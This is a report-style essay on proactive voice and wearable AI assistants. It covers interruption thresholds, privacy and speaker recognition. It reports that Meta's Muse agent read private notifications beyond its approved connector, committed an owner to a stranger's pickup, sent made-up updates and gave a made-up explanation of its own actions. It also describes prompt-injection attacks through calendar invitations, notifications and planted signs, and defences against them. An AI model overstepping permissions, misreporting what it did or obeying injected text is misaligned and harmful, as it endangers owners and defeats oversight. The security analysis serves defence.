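If a wanted warning about missing a train does nine times as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the agent should speak even if it is only a little over 10% sure the owner wants the warning. For a podcast suggestion whose benefit is no greater than the harm of interrupting, it should be over 50% sure. If the owner is cycling through heavy traffic, the harm might be nine times the benefit, which raises the threshold to 90%. The agent has to estimate the benefit, the harm and how likely the owner is to want the message, and the harm depends on things it may not be able to sense, such as whether the owner is concentrating.

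Even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an agent's messages unwanted, because the moments when people want help are rare. Suppose a pair of smart glasses checks whether to speak once a minute for 16 hours, or 960 times a day, and the owner would welcome help at ten of those moments. If the glasses speak up at 90% of those ten moments and 5% of the others, they will give nine useful messages and about 48 unwanted ones. Even if they speak up at only 1% of the others, slightly more than half of their messages will be unwanted. An assistant that waits for a wake word has a much easier task, because the owner has already chosen the moment.

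In *Proactive Agent* (2025), Lu and colleagues trained language models to offer help based on what people were doing at a computer. Their best model missed very few opportunities to help, but about half of its offers were unwelcome. Its F1 score, which combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of opportunities it caught, was 66%.

Better timing can help. *ProMemAssist* (2025), by Pu, Zhang and colleagues, describes smart glasses that estimate what the wearer is holding in working memory and weigh the value of a message against the disruption it would cause. Twelve people used the glasses during mentally demanding tasks. The system spoke more selectively than a version that relied on a language model alone to decide when to speak, and people engaged more with what it offered. A laboratory study this small can't show whether people would still welcome the messages after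 a month.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 programmers worked faster with an AI assistant that offered help unasked than with one that waited for a prompt, but the unprompted help also interrupted their work. It was less disruptive when the screen showed what the assistant was doing and which part of the code it was working on. Earphones and glasses without a display have no obvious way to do the same, because a spoken status report would also interrupt the user.

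Yuan and colleagues add that an agent that offers help unprompted can reveal sensitive information or act when it is unsure what the user wants. A reminder about a medical appointment that would be useful on a phone may be embarrassing if a speaker reads it aloud at dinner.

### Muse's unprompted messages

The best-documented case of proactive behaviour going wrong involves Muse. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they didn't want. The posts concern Muse on phones and computers before the Muse Charm went on sale, but the Charm gives its owner access to the same agent.

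One employee used Muse for regular updates on tides and fishing weather. In early November it added, "BTW, two bank updates," and gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed. Constantin recounts that Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table, and the employee who received the offer said it was "not my conversation."

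A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the internal feedback group that Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to be hallucinating (making things up) in response. He wrote that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety". Some users also got updates on Bitcoin balances, according to the Fortune article *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026).

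This explanation is plausible because a model told to send an engaging update may produce text that looks like one even when it has no real news. A balance given to the cent isn't necessarily real, since a language model can generate "$2,722.58" as easily as "about $3,000". But Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. Ma calls the messages confirmed hallucinations but doesn't say who confirmed them. Meta could settle the matter by checking whether those figures appeared anywhere in its systems before Muse sent them, and letting an outsider verify the result.

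In other cases, Muse referred to real information, so hallucination can't explain them. It reminded one employee to answer a message that her sister really had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," the employee wrote. A colleague who had also received unexpected messages found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on his Android phone.

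Signal's encryption does not prevent this. It protects a message on its way between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it. If the notification shows the text, any app with permission to read notifications can read it too.

Paul tried to reproduce the access with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, it used its access to notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases Muse bypassed the "Connector" tool that owners are supposed to use to link apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. These tests are stronger evidence than the posts because other people can try the same methods, but they don't show how often Muse uses those methods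 without being asked.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations that Meta had already dealt with, and that Muse can access other apps only with people's explicit permission. Meta also told Ma that employees and the public use different versions of Muse, that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac owners must confirm screen recording and accessibility access again in the settings.

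The account of the permission as opt-in seems to conflict with the employee's report that it was on by default. He may have had a different version, or he may have agreed to the permission during setup without realising what it covered. Either way, "Muse can read notifications" is technically accurate, but owners may well agree to it without thinking that it lets an agent read private messages from other people.

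A dispute in September shows how hard it is to reconstruct such an incident afterwards. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse had read private chats in the Messages app on his Mac without permission, and Meta denied it. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes how a software developer wrote code to try to read the same message database on his own Mac. The operating system blocked the code, and displayed a warning when he tried to go through another app. He concluded that Muse probably hadn't read the database without consent, but he didn't test the screenshot route that Reuters later found. Muse's first explanation of how it got the messages was also made up, so asking the agent what it did is unreliable. In the week of the Reuters article, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data.

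The reports aren't enough to calculate an error rate. More than 10 million people had downloaded Muse by then, and many of the posts came from a group set up to collect complaints. Two dozen complaints could mean that such messages are very rare, or that most people who get one don't report it.

### Approval steps and what they cost

The usual remedy for mistaken actions is an approval step. How well it works depends on what the owner thinks they are agreeing to.

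*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in late September, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about it.

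Muse apparently had permission to do all of this. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said Meta planned to make the permission prompt clearer.

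The permission covered a tool, but the owner was thinking about the consequences of using it. Permission to "send Marketplace messages" includes telling a buyer that the keyboard is black, accepting $40 for it, disclosing an address and promising that someone is at home. Only the first is harmless in nearly every case. Better software would ask again before sending a message that commits the owner to something or reveals where they live, even through an approved tool. But recognising such messages probably requires another model, which will sometimes be wrong. "Yep, I'm here!" was also a grounding error that no permission screen would fix, because Muse had no information, or the wrong information, about where Robb was.

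Asking about everything isn't a good solution either, because people who see the same request many times a day start agreeing out of habit. Phones already had this problem. Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. In the coffee example, an owner who catches 80% of wrong orders lets 8% of all orders go wrong. If habit reduces the share they catch to 20%, wrong orders rise to 32%, almost as many as with no approval step. The owner still has to answer every request, and may believe the orders are being checked.

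Careful review is harder without a screen. Suppose the agent says, "One kilogram of Hill Street decaf, ground, 19 dollars a month, delivered to 14 Park Road. Shall I order it?" This takes about eight seconds to say at a normal pace and contains five of the errors in the table: the size, the decaf, the grind, the subscription and the old address. The owner has to catch all five in one hearing, perhaps while crossing a road. They may also not want to have the conversation in public.

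A shorter summary is easier to follow but can hide errors. "Your usual coffee for 19 dollars, shall I order it?" sounds fine, and the price is the only hint that something is wrong. If the model that misread the label also writes the summary, it will describe the intended order rather than the actual one. It is safer for ordinary software to build the summary from the shop's order data and list any changes from the last order first.

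An agent can also ask for approval less often if it makes more of its actions reversible. It can save a draft instead of sending it, wait a few minutes before sending a message, or hold a purchase until the owner next picks up a phone. Waiting is less of a problem for a coffee order than for concert tickets, which can sell out. The Muse Charm has a small touchscreen, but few people will want to read a hotel's cancellation terms on it before they approve a booking.

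### The Humane Ai Pin and the Rabbit R1

The first wearable and pocket devices built around language models mostly failed in a simpler way, by not working as intended. Humane's Ai Pin cost $699 plus $24 a month. The wearer tapped it and spoke, and it answered aloud or projected text onto their palm. Reviewers in April 2024 found it slow, often wrong and prone to overheating. At launch it couldn't set a timer, which conventional assistants had done for over a decade. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy much of the company for $116 million. Humane switched off the service at the end of that month, which left the pins nearly useless because they depended on its servers.

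The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device with a small screen, began shipping in the same month as the Ai Pin. Rabbit promised a "large action model" that would learn to operate apps as a person does. At launch, owners could connect only four services: Spotify for music, Uber for rides, DoorDash for food and Midjourney for generating images. Reviewers had trouble getting even these to work reliably. Rabbit continued to update the R1, later adding an agent that could use websites more generally.

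Both devices asked people to carry something extra for tasks that a phone already did faster. Since then, language models have become far better at long sequences of tool calls, and speech models have become faster and better at handling interruptions. Muse can use ordinary websites, so it isn't limited to a handful of partners, and its owner has some chance of finding a mistake by checking its list of actions.

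These improvements have changed which failures matter most. When an Ai Pin misunderstood a request, it usually wasted its owner's time, but an agent that can negotiate a sale, read notifications and book a room can do real harm if it makes a similar mistake, even while the owner is asleep. The Charm also still depends on servers, so if Meta shut Muse down, it would lose its agent just as the Ai Pin did.

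## Can someone other than the owner control the assistant?

Most people who give commands to someone else's assistant mean no harm. In the Tom's Guide article *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa+*, a journalist recalls that on Black Friday she heard Alexa+ at the other end of the house confirming an order. Her young children had asked for the add-on, and it was soon playing in nearly every room.

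### Children, visitors and televisions

Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday* criticizes Alexa+ for reading out orders and calendar entries to whoever asks, which lets children find out about their presents. A recorded voice can also trigger Alexa. When the novelist John Green jokingly told Alexa in a video to order copies of his book, at least a handful of viewers' devices responded, according to Popular Science's *How to keep your kid from ordering four pounds of cookies*.

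Makers restrict only a speaker's more sensitive functions, because visitors need to turn on the lights too. If the owner has set up Voice Match, Google's speaker recognition, Google Assistant treats an unfamiliar voice as a guest and withholds personal results such as email. Google warns that if nobody has set up Voice Match and the owner has allowed personal results, anyone can get them. Guests can play music and films from the account of whoever set up Voice Match first, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

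Amazon lets owners limit voice purchases to recognised people. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this setting doesn't cover digital purchases, including Alexa skills, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the children's order. Owners can also require a four-digit spoken code, but a child who overhears the code can use it.

In principle, a language model could use context to work out that a command came from the television. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 acted video clips. In 14 of them, the right response was to do nothing, for example because the speech came from a television or was meant for another person. The other three contained two genuine commands and a real fall. The study tested nine set-ups of AI models that process images, some of which also process sound. Eight of the nine acted wrongly in at most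 one of the 14 clips, but eight also did nothing in any of the three clips that called for action, and all nine missed the fall. A program that never acted would have scored 82%. The test is tiny and used fairly small models, but it shows why a low rate of mistaken actions can be misleading.

### How speaker recognition works, and how often it fails

To recognise a speaker, the software first asks each member of the household for a few sentences. A neural network turns these into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that depends on how someone sounds more than on what they say. When a request arrives, the network makes a new list, a, and compares it with the stored list, b:

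similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. If it passes a threshold, the software accepts the speaker. Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to accept someone who sounds similar, such as the owner's sister, but more likely to reject the owner, who can sound different with a cold. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects the right person as often as it accepts someone else.

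On a standard test that uses speech from online videos, one recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14%, but conditions in a home are harder. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems under eleven kinds of condition, such as distant microphones, overlapping voices and very short recordings. The best system averaged about 10%, and the leading ones had error rates of 20% to 22% on accents and dialects. The length of the recording also mattered a great deal, and a command such as "Lights off" takes about a second to say. On one set of recordings, the average error rate of all 18 systems was 31% with half a second of speech and under 5% with three seconds.

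The test didn't include Amazon's or Google's systems. A home speaker also has some advantages, since it hears the same few people through the same microphones every day. *HyVox* (2026), a design for low-power devices, picked the right person 96.6% of the time in households of eight and about 99.6% in households of two. But choosing among known voices is easier than rejecting a stranger, and rejection is harder in a larger household because there are more voices a visitor might sound like.

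At a 10% equal error rate, the assistant would refuse one in ten of its owner's requests. Few people would put up with that, so a maker would be tempted to lower the threshold, which would admit more strangers. It makes more sense to use a low threshold for choosing a playlist and a high one, possibly with a code, for sending email.

Speech-to-speech models receive the sound itself, so they could in principle recognise the speaker without separate software, but so far they seem to be worse at it than dedicated software. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), an audio language model that used a small dedicated voiceprint program beat every model in the comparison that worked from the audio alone. This may partly explain why the voice agents in μ-Bench so often made tool calls in the wrong person's name.

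### Cloned voices

These error rates come from people speaking in their own voices. A voice-cloning model uses a recording of someone, sometimes only a few seconds long, to generate new speech that sounds like them. Developers commonly measure the likeness with a speaker-recognition model, so a good clone has already passed a test much like the one the assistant uses.

Google warns owners of Google Assistant that a similar voice might be enough to send an email or view their calendar. There is little public evidence on how often cloned voices fool the assistants people own. An attacker would also need a recording of the owner and a way to play the cloned voice near the device, which rules out most strangers but not a former partner or a flatmate.

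It is safest to use voice recognition for convenience, not as proof of identity, but some settings do treat it as proof. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes an option that asks for the spoken code only when Alexa doesn't recognise the speaker, so someone who successfully cloned a recognised voice wouldn't need the code. The Muse Charm checks a fingerprint, which is harder to copy from a distance than a voice.

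### Ultrasound, lasers and hidden commands

In the late 2010s, security researchers found ways to give assistants commands that nobody nearby would notice. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, recounts some of this work, including commands hidden in music. In 2017, a team at Zhejiang University in China showed that Siri, Alexa and other assistants could respond to commands sent as ultrasound, which people can't hear but some microphones turn into an ordinary speech signal. Two years later, researchers in Michigan and Tokyo found that they could also send commands by varying the brightness of a laser, in one test from 110 metres away. In 2022, Security Boulevard's *Amazon Echos Hack Themselves, Fraud Is Flourishing on Zelle* reported a new attack that made Echo speakers issue commands to themselves.

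An ordinary software update can't entirely fix the ultrasound and laser problems, because they arise in the microphone. Designers can filter out ultrasound, cover the microphone opening to block light, or reject a signal that only one of several microphones picks up. It is unclear how many current devices have these protections. An attacker needs equipment and must be near the device or in sight of it, and the assistant's spoken reply may give the attack away. For most owners, a stranger who can send them an email is now a more realistic threat.

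### Why a language model may obey an email

A conventional assistant treats the title of a calendar entry only as text to read aloud. If someone names a meeting "Turn off the heating", the assistant reads out those words and leaves the heating on.

A language model doesn't keep text and commands apart in this way. When the owner asks what is on tomorrow, the calendar entries go into the same prompt as the question, and the model processes it all as a single sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the owner's words more weight. But the markers are only more tokens, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong part of the prompt but doesn't rule it out. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way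 to do this, because they use the same process to interpret an instruction and a text that contains one.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found evidence in February 2026 that models judge who is speaking partly by style. According to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, text from any source could pass as trusted if it imitated a trusted source. In tests on various models, such text got agents to leak data 61% of the time.

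Indirect prompt injection is security researchers' term for an attack through outside material. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a shared document. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password or any contact with the assistant.

### The calendar-invitation study

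In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) report the most detailed public test on a real voice assistant. They attacked Google's Gemini on the web and on phones, as well as the Gemini-based version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and homes.

In a typical attack, the researchers sent the owner a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the owner later asked about the week's events, the calendar tool passed the title to the main model along with the real meetings. Google had blocked one tool from starting another, but the title stayed in the conversation. When the owner then replied with something ordinary, such as thanks, the main model followed the planted instructions itself. In the researchers' home, it opened a motorised window, switched on a boiler and turned on lights. Other versions of the attack deleted appointments, started a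 video call that showed the owner, and sent meeting titles or email subject lines to an outside server.

The researchers rated each threat by combining its worst effect with how easy it would be to carry out, using a method adapted from car security. They then estimated what the ratings would be with a set of defences in place.

| Effect | Rating without defences | Estimated rating with defences |
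|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the owner | Critical | Medium |
| Copying emails | Critical | Medium |
| Finding the owner's location | High | Low |
| Switching on the boiler or lights | High | Low |
| Deleting appointments | Medium | Very low |

The paper puts the share of threats rated high or worse at 73%, although its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. A more important problem is that it uses "likelihood" to mean how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it, which is why switching on a lamp is rated "high". The 14 threats also include a self-spreading email attack that the paper describes but didn't carry out. Even so, the demonstrations show that a stranger with an email address and no special equipment could operate parts of someone's home.

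Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google said it had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. Google deployed these protections to all users before the study came out.

The right-hand column of the table is a judgement, not the result of a new test. It assumes that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation to get past the full set of defences. In August 2025, however, Yair's company, SafeBreach, reported another method of attack. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes how instructions in ordinary WhatsApp, Slack or text messages could reach Gemini when the owner asked it to read out notifications. Some were in foreign languages or in parts of a link that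 Gemini processed but didn't read aloud. The instructions could make Gemini start video calls, control a home or save false entries in its long-term memory.

Google improved its classifiers in mid-November 2025, and SafeBreach published the details the following June. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. The second attack shows how soon a researcher who knows the system can find a new way to attack it, but it doesn't disprove the first study's estimate, because Google may not have adopted every defence that study assumed.

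Comparable studies of Alexa+ and Siri AI are hard to find. The scarcity of studies is weak evidence of safety, since both assistants also feed the owner's messages or documents to a language model. Muse can read push notifications on some Android phones, so text from a stranger could reach it much as it reached Gemini. Whether Muse would act on the text depends on Meta's checks, which outsiders have not publicly measured.

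### Signs and voices around a wearable agent

If an assistant has a camera, attackers can also put text where the camera will see it. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed misleading instructions, placed them in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. They gave the photos to 12 AI models along with questions a wearer might ask. In one example, the question was whether the way ahead was safe, and the photo showed stairs near a sign with instructions to call the floor flat. A wrong answer could hurt a blind person who relies on the glasses to describe a room.

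The researchers also built a filter that finds all the text in a picture, has a language model score how much each piece looks like a planted instruction, and blurs the suspicious pieces before the main model receives the picture. The table shows how often the attack on the stairs question worked.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 8% |
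| GPT-4o | 62% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet | 62% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks immune, but on another task, signs got it to describe people negatively 92% of the time. Resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 photos. All the models in the table are also some way behind the current ones. Attacks on the Qwen model worked less often from farther away, with an average success rate across the tasks of 67% at one metre and 29% at two and a half metres.

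Li and colleagues measured wrong answers, not unwanted purchases or messages, and they didn't test the assistant built into the glasses. In a system like VisionClaw, though, the model that sees the sign also writes the task for the agent that acts, so a sign that fools the model could result in an order that looks as if it came from the owner.

A second voice speaking at the same time as the owner can also control the assistant. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes one case in which the owner asked for more air conditioning and the agent switched off the burglar alarm. In another, the owner asked it to pay a water bill and it removed the limit on transactions. The study lists these as critical failures, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed. They matter for devices that start with a button or a fingerprint, because that check shows who opened the conversation but not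 whose words the microphone picks up afterwards.

### Lights compared with email, location and money

The risk depends on which devices the assistant controls. An attacker who controls only the lamps can annoy or frighten someone, and the owner will notice as soon as the lights change. An attacker who controls the heating can run up the bill, and one who controls a window or lock can let in a burglar. A conventional speaker with a few lamps holds little worth stealing and reads almost nothing written by strangers.

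A wearable agent is more exposed in both respects. It may read email, web pages and street signs in a single afternoon, and any of them could contain instructions. Email access is especially valuable to an attacker because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An attacker who can make the agent read and forward that email may get into accounts the owner never connected to the agent. Location data can show that nobody is at home. Payments can be hard to reverse, and an owner walking down the street may not notice that the agent has forwarded a private email.

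An agent is most vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, read untrusted material and send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities makes theft much harder. A recording pendant that can't send messages by itself lacks the third. Alexa+ can have all three if its owner connects enough accounts.

### What the defences can do

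The most thorough defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the owner says, "Find the dentist's address in my email and add it to my calendar." One model receives only that sentence and writes a plan to search the email, extract an address and update the calendar. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't forward anything, and the plan doesn't include that step.

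An attacker could still supply a false address. The method also fails when the owner wants the agent to follow instructions it reads, as in "do whatever the school's email asks". The plan then has to depend on the email, and the software can't know in advance which requests in the email the owner would accept.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a related check. The software compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside material, and asks the owner to confirm if the actions differ. If the owner asks about tomorrow's meetings and the assistant would open a window only after reading the outside material, the difference would expose the attack. Running the model twice adds cost and perhaps delay, and the check would also interrupt many legitimate tasks in which an email is supposed to change what the assistant does.

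Limited permissions are simpler and don't depend on the model's judgement. An agent that may read email but not send it can't forward the inbox by email, however convincing the planted text is. It might still leak the contents through a web address it opens, which is how some of the calendar attacks got data out, so the limits have to cover every route. Muse's Sentinel process, which runs outside the agent's reach and checks all outgoing traffic, is meant to do this. Limiting permissions also makes the agent less useful, because each one the owner withholds rules out some of the tasks people buy an agent for.

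Requiring the owner's approval can stop an attack at the last moment, but a hijacked agent may describe a harmful action as routine. The owner is likely to approve it if the request arrives just after they have asked for something similar.

Filters are easier to add to an existing product, and the results with the printed signs show that they can help a lot. However, those signs were not designed to beat the filter. A real attacker can change the wording and try again. If a filter catches 99% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

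1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An email provider can tolerate that rate for spam because one advertisement in an inbox does little damage, but one successful attack on an agent with access to a bank account may be enough to cause serious harm. A stricter filter could blur a sign that someone wearing glasses needs to read. It also brings back the problem from the acted household scenes, where models avoided most wrong actions by refusing nearly everything.

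In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in browsers run by AI agents, CyberScoop reported, although automated searches for new attacks, further training and safeguards around the model could reduce the danger. An owner's most dependable protection is still to leave the bank account and main inbox unconnected unless the agent needs them.

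## What do these devices record about their owners, and who sees it?

Even without an attack, the company that runs an assistant receives much of what the owner says. A single request can create several records, and deleting one doesn't delete the rest.

### From the microphone to the server

Suppose someone tells an Echo speaker, "Alexa, remind me to call the clinic about my results." When the speaker detects the wake word, it lights up and starts uploading audio. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the upload includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word and ends when Alexa determines that the exchange is over.

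Amazon's servers transcribe the request, set the reminder and reply. The owner can delete the recording and transcript in the Alexa app, but Amazon may keep the reminder, so that it still works, and a record of what Alexa did. It may also keep files the owner has shared, their product searches and anything they asked Alexa to remember. If they complained about an answer, it keeps a copy of that transcript too. Amazon can keep using models it has already trained on the data.

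When an owner joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets the speaker record and respond to another request after a reply without the owner saying "Alexa" again. The light still shows when the speaker is recording, and a button on it cuts power to the microphones.

Google promises that its home devices follow a similar rule and send audio only when they detect someone addressing the assistant or when the owner uses a feature that needs sound. Some devices can also record sounds other than speech. If the owner turns on sleep tracking, the second-generation Nest Hub, a smart display, keeps the sound of coughing and snoring on the device but sends Google a log of those events.

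A wearable that takes meeting notes records from when its owner starts it until they stop it, with no wake word to limit what it captures. An hour's meeting at an ordinary speaking pace produces about 9,000 words, while a spoken command is often under ten.

### False activations

A false activation, which Amazon calls a "false wake", uploads speech that nobody meant for the assistant. Amazon's servers check the audio again for the wake word, a step that the company's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls cloud verification. If the servers don't find the wake word, they can end the upload, but they have already received the first moments of audio.

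For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois and colleagues placed popular smart speakers near a loudspeaker and played 134 hours of television shows, in two rounds, in both the United States and Britain. They filmed the speakers' lights and monitored their network traffic to detect each activation. The speakers had up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words of dialogue. On some devices, one in ten false activations lasted at least ten seconds. At the highest hourly rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would have nearly four false activations a day, or about 1,400 a year.

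The other study, *Unacceptable, Where Is My Privacy?* by Schönherr and colleagues, tested eleven smart speakers for sounds that wake them by accident. It found that words such as "unacceptable" and "election" could wake Alexa.

These rates describe speakers that are now at least six years old, and wake-word detection has probably improved since then. But in Follow Up Mode, Alexa+ accepts speech without a wake word for a period, so the speaker has to determine from the speech itself whether someone is still talking to it. A useful modern test would replay the same shows to current speakers with that mode on and then off.

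The most recent evidence on wearables comes from owners' complaints. In October, *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that an owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had found ordinary conversations saved in the Meta AI app as both audio and text. The owner said this had happened with three pairs after a software update, even though they had turned off the setting that lets the glasses respond without "Hey Meta". Several other owners described similar activations.

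Meta replied that it had resolved the issue and reminded people that they can delete their voice logs. It didn't explain the fault or say what had happened to the audio (Arntz, 2026, *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase*). One user has since filed a proposed class action in California (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). Meta's reply suggests that the fault was real, but we can't tell from a handful of complaints how many of its glasses were affected.

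Google (2025) warned users of its Gemini phone app that if a noise resembling "Hey Google" accidentally activates the app and it responds, the app treats what follows like any other request. If activity saving is on, a person could review it.

### What the makers keep

The table compares the companies' own rules. The Alexa+ column uses Amazon's policy from late October 2026, the Gemini for Home column uses Google's from June, and the Siri AI column uses Apple's from September 14, the day it released Siri AI. The Muse column uses what Meta had disclosed about the Charm by December 2. "Not stated" means the company hasn't addressed the point in those policies or disclosures. A dash means the question is open, and the company may well have a rule.

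| | Alexa+ | Siri AI | Gemini for Home | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the company keep audio? | Owner can choose 3 months, 18 months or no saving | Apple's servers keep nothing after answering | Activity: 18 months by default; owner can choose 3, 36 or no limit | Not stated for meetings recorded on the Charm |
| How long does it keep text? | As for audio, but 30 days if the owner saves no audio | Apple's servers keep nothing after answering | Same as above | – |
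| Do people review requests? | Yes, a very small sample | No access to requests on Apple's AI servers | – | – |
| Do requests train models? | Yes | Apple may study overall trends if the owner shares analytics | Yes, if Home History is on | – |
| Do requests guide advertising? | – | Not stated | Audio no; text of requests to Google Assistant may | – |

Google keeps requests for 18 months, so an owner who makes 20 a day would have about 11,000 on file at any time. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, saving depends on two settings, Voice Match and Home History, and owners can turn Home History off. While it is on, Google may use the activity to train generative models.

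Google doesn't use audio recordings to personalise ads, but it may use the text of a question to Google Assistant, even one about the weather. This distinction makes little difference to the owner, because what they asked is usually more useful to an advertiser than how they sounded. Google's rule refers to "your Assistant" and doesn't mention Gemini for Home by name.

Amazon told reporters in 2022 that records of purchases and songs requested through Alexa could influence the ads a customer sees. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its Meta AI chatbot to choose ads. That policy is older than Muse, so it doesn't establish what Meta does with an agent's records.

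### Who listens

Companies employ people to review recordings because a speech recogniser can't detect its own mistakes. In Amazon's example, a reviewer notices that a customer asked about the weather in Austin but Alexa transcribed the city as Boston. The correction then becomes training data.

Much of the public learned of this in 2019, when journalists reported that contractors were listening to recordings from all three conventional assistants. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 leaked Google Assistant recordings and found 153 (about 15%) in which nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. The recordings weren't a random sample, so this figure isn't a false-activation rate. Google said at the time that its reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings.

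After these reports, Apple stopped keeping Siri audio unless the owner opts in, but it continued to keep text. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, it may keep transcripts for up to two years, and a small reviewed subset for longer. Apple files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so it can't easily assemble one person's requests into a history. Apple also says it won't use them to build a marketing profile. The random identifier offers less protection when a request itself identifies someone, as in "text my wife that the biopsy is on Tuesday at St Mary's".

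Apple wrote that policy seven months before it released Siri AI. Similar rules presumably still apply to owners whose phones can't run Siri AI. For Siri AI, the policy is hard to reconcile with Apple's promise that nobody at the company can access requests on its AI servers, since Apple would need access to transcripts to review them. But the promise covers only the servers, and Apple could still receive text by another route. For example, if owners opt in to sharing and turn on the ChatGPT extension, Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* allows the company to store all their requests, with audio.

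Deleting chat history also may not remove chats that human reviewers have seen. According to Terms.Law, Google keeps reviewed Gemini app chats for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deletes their history. Google may handle Gemini for Home differently.

Cameras increase the privacy risk. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reports that contractors can review footage that owners send to Meta AI. Keverenge recalls that some contractors described footage of people in bathrooms. Most owners who ask the glasses a question probably don't expect a stranger to look at the picture.

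### The Echo setting that Amazon removed

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners in the United States could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With it on, the speaker converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon still received every request, but not the voice, the tone or the conversation in the background. According to Gizmodo, the setting was available on the latest Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15.

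Amazon emailed these owners to say it was ending the setting because Alexa's new generative AI features depend on the processing power of its cloud. Anyone who did nothing would move to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon receives the audio, processes it, then deletes it. The Independent reported that only about 0.03% of Echo users had turned the old setting on.

Amazon's stated reason is only partly convincing. A large language model does need a server, but a model that works from text could have kept using transcripts made in the home. Alexa+, however, includes parts of a speech-to-speech model, which needs the sound itself. To keep the setting, Amazon would also have had to maintain a separate speech recogniser for very few people. The 0.03% figure is weak evidence that owners didn't care, because most Echo models never offered the setting and those that did left it off by default.

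Alexa's speaker recognition feature, Voice ID, relies on saved recordings. Owners who choose not to save any recordings lose Voice ID and can no longer limit voice purchases to recognised people.

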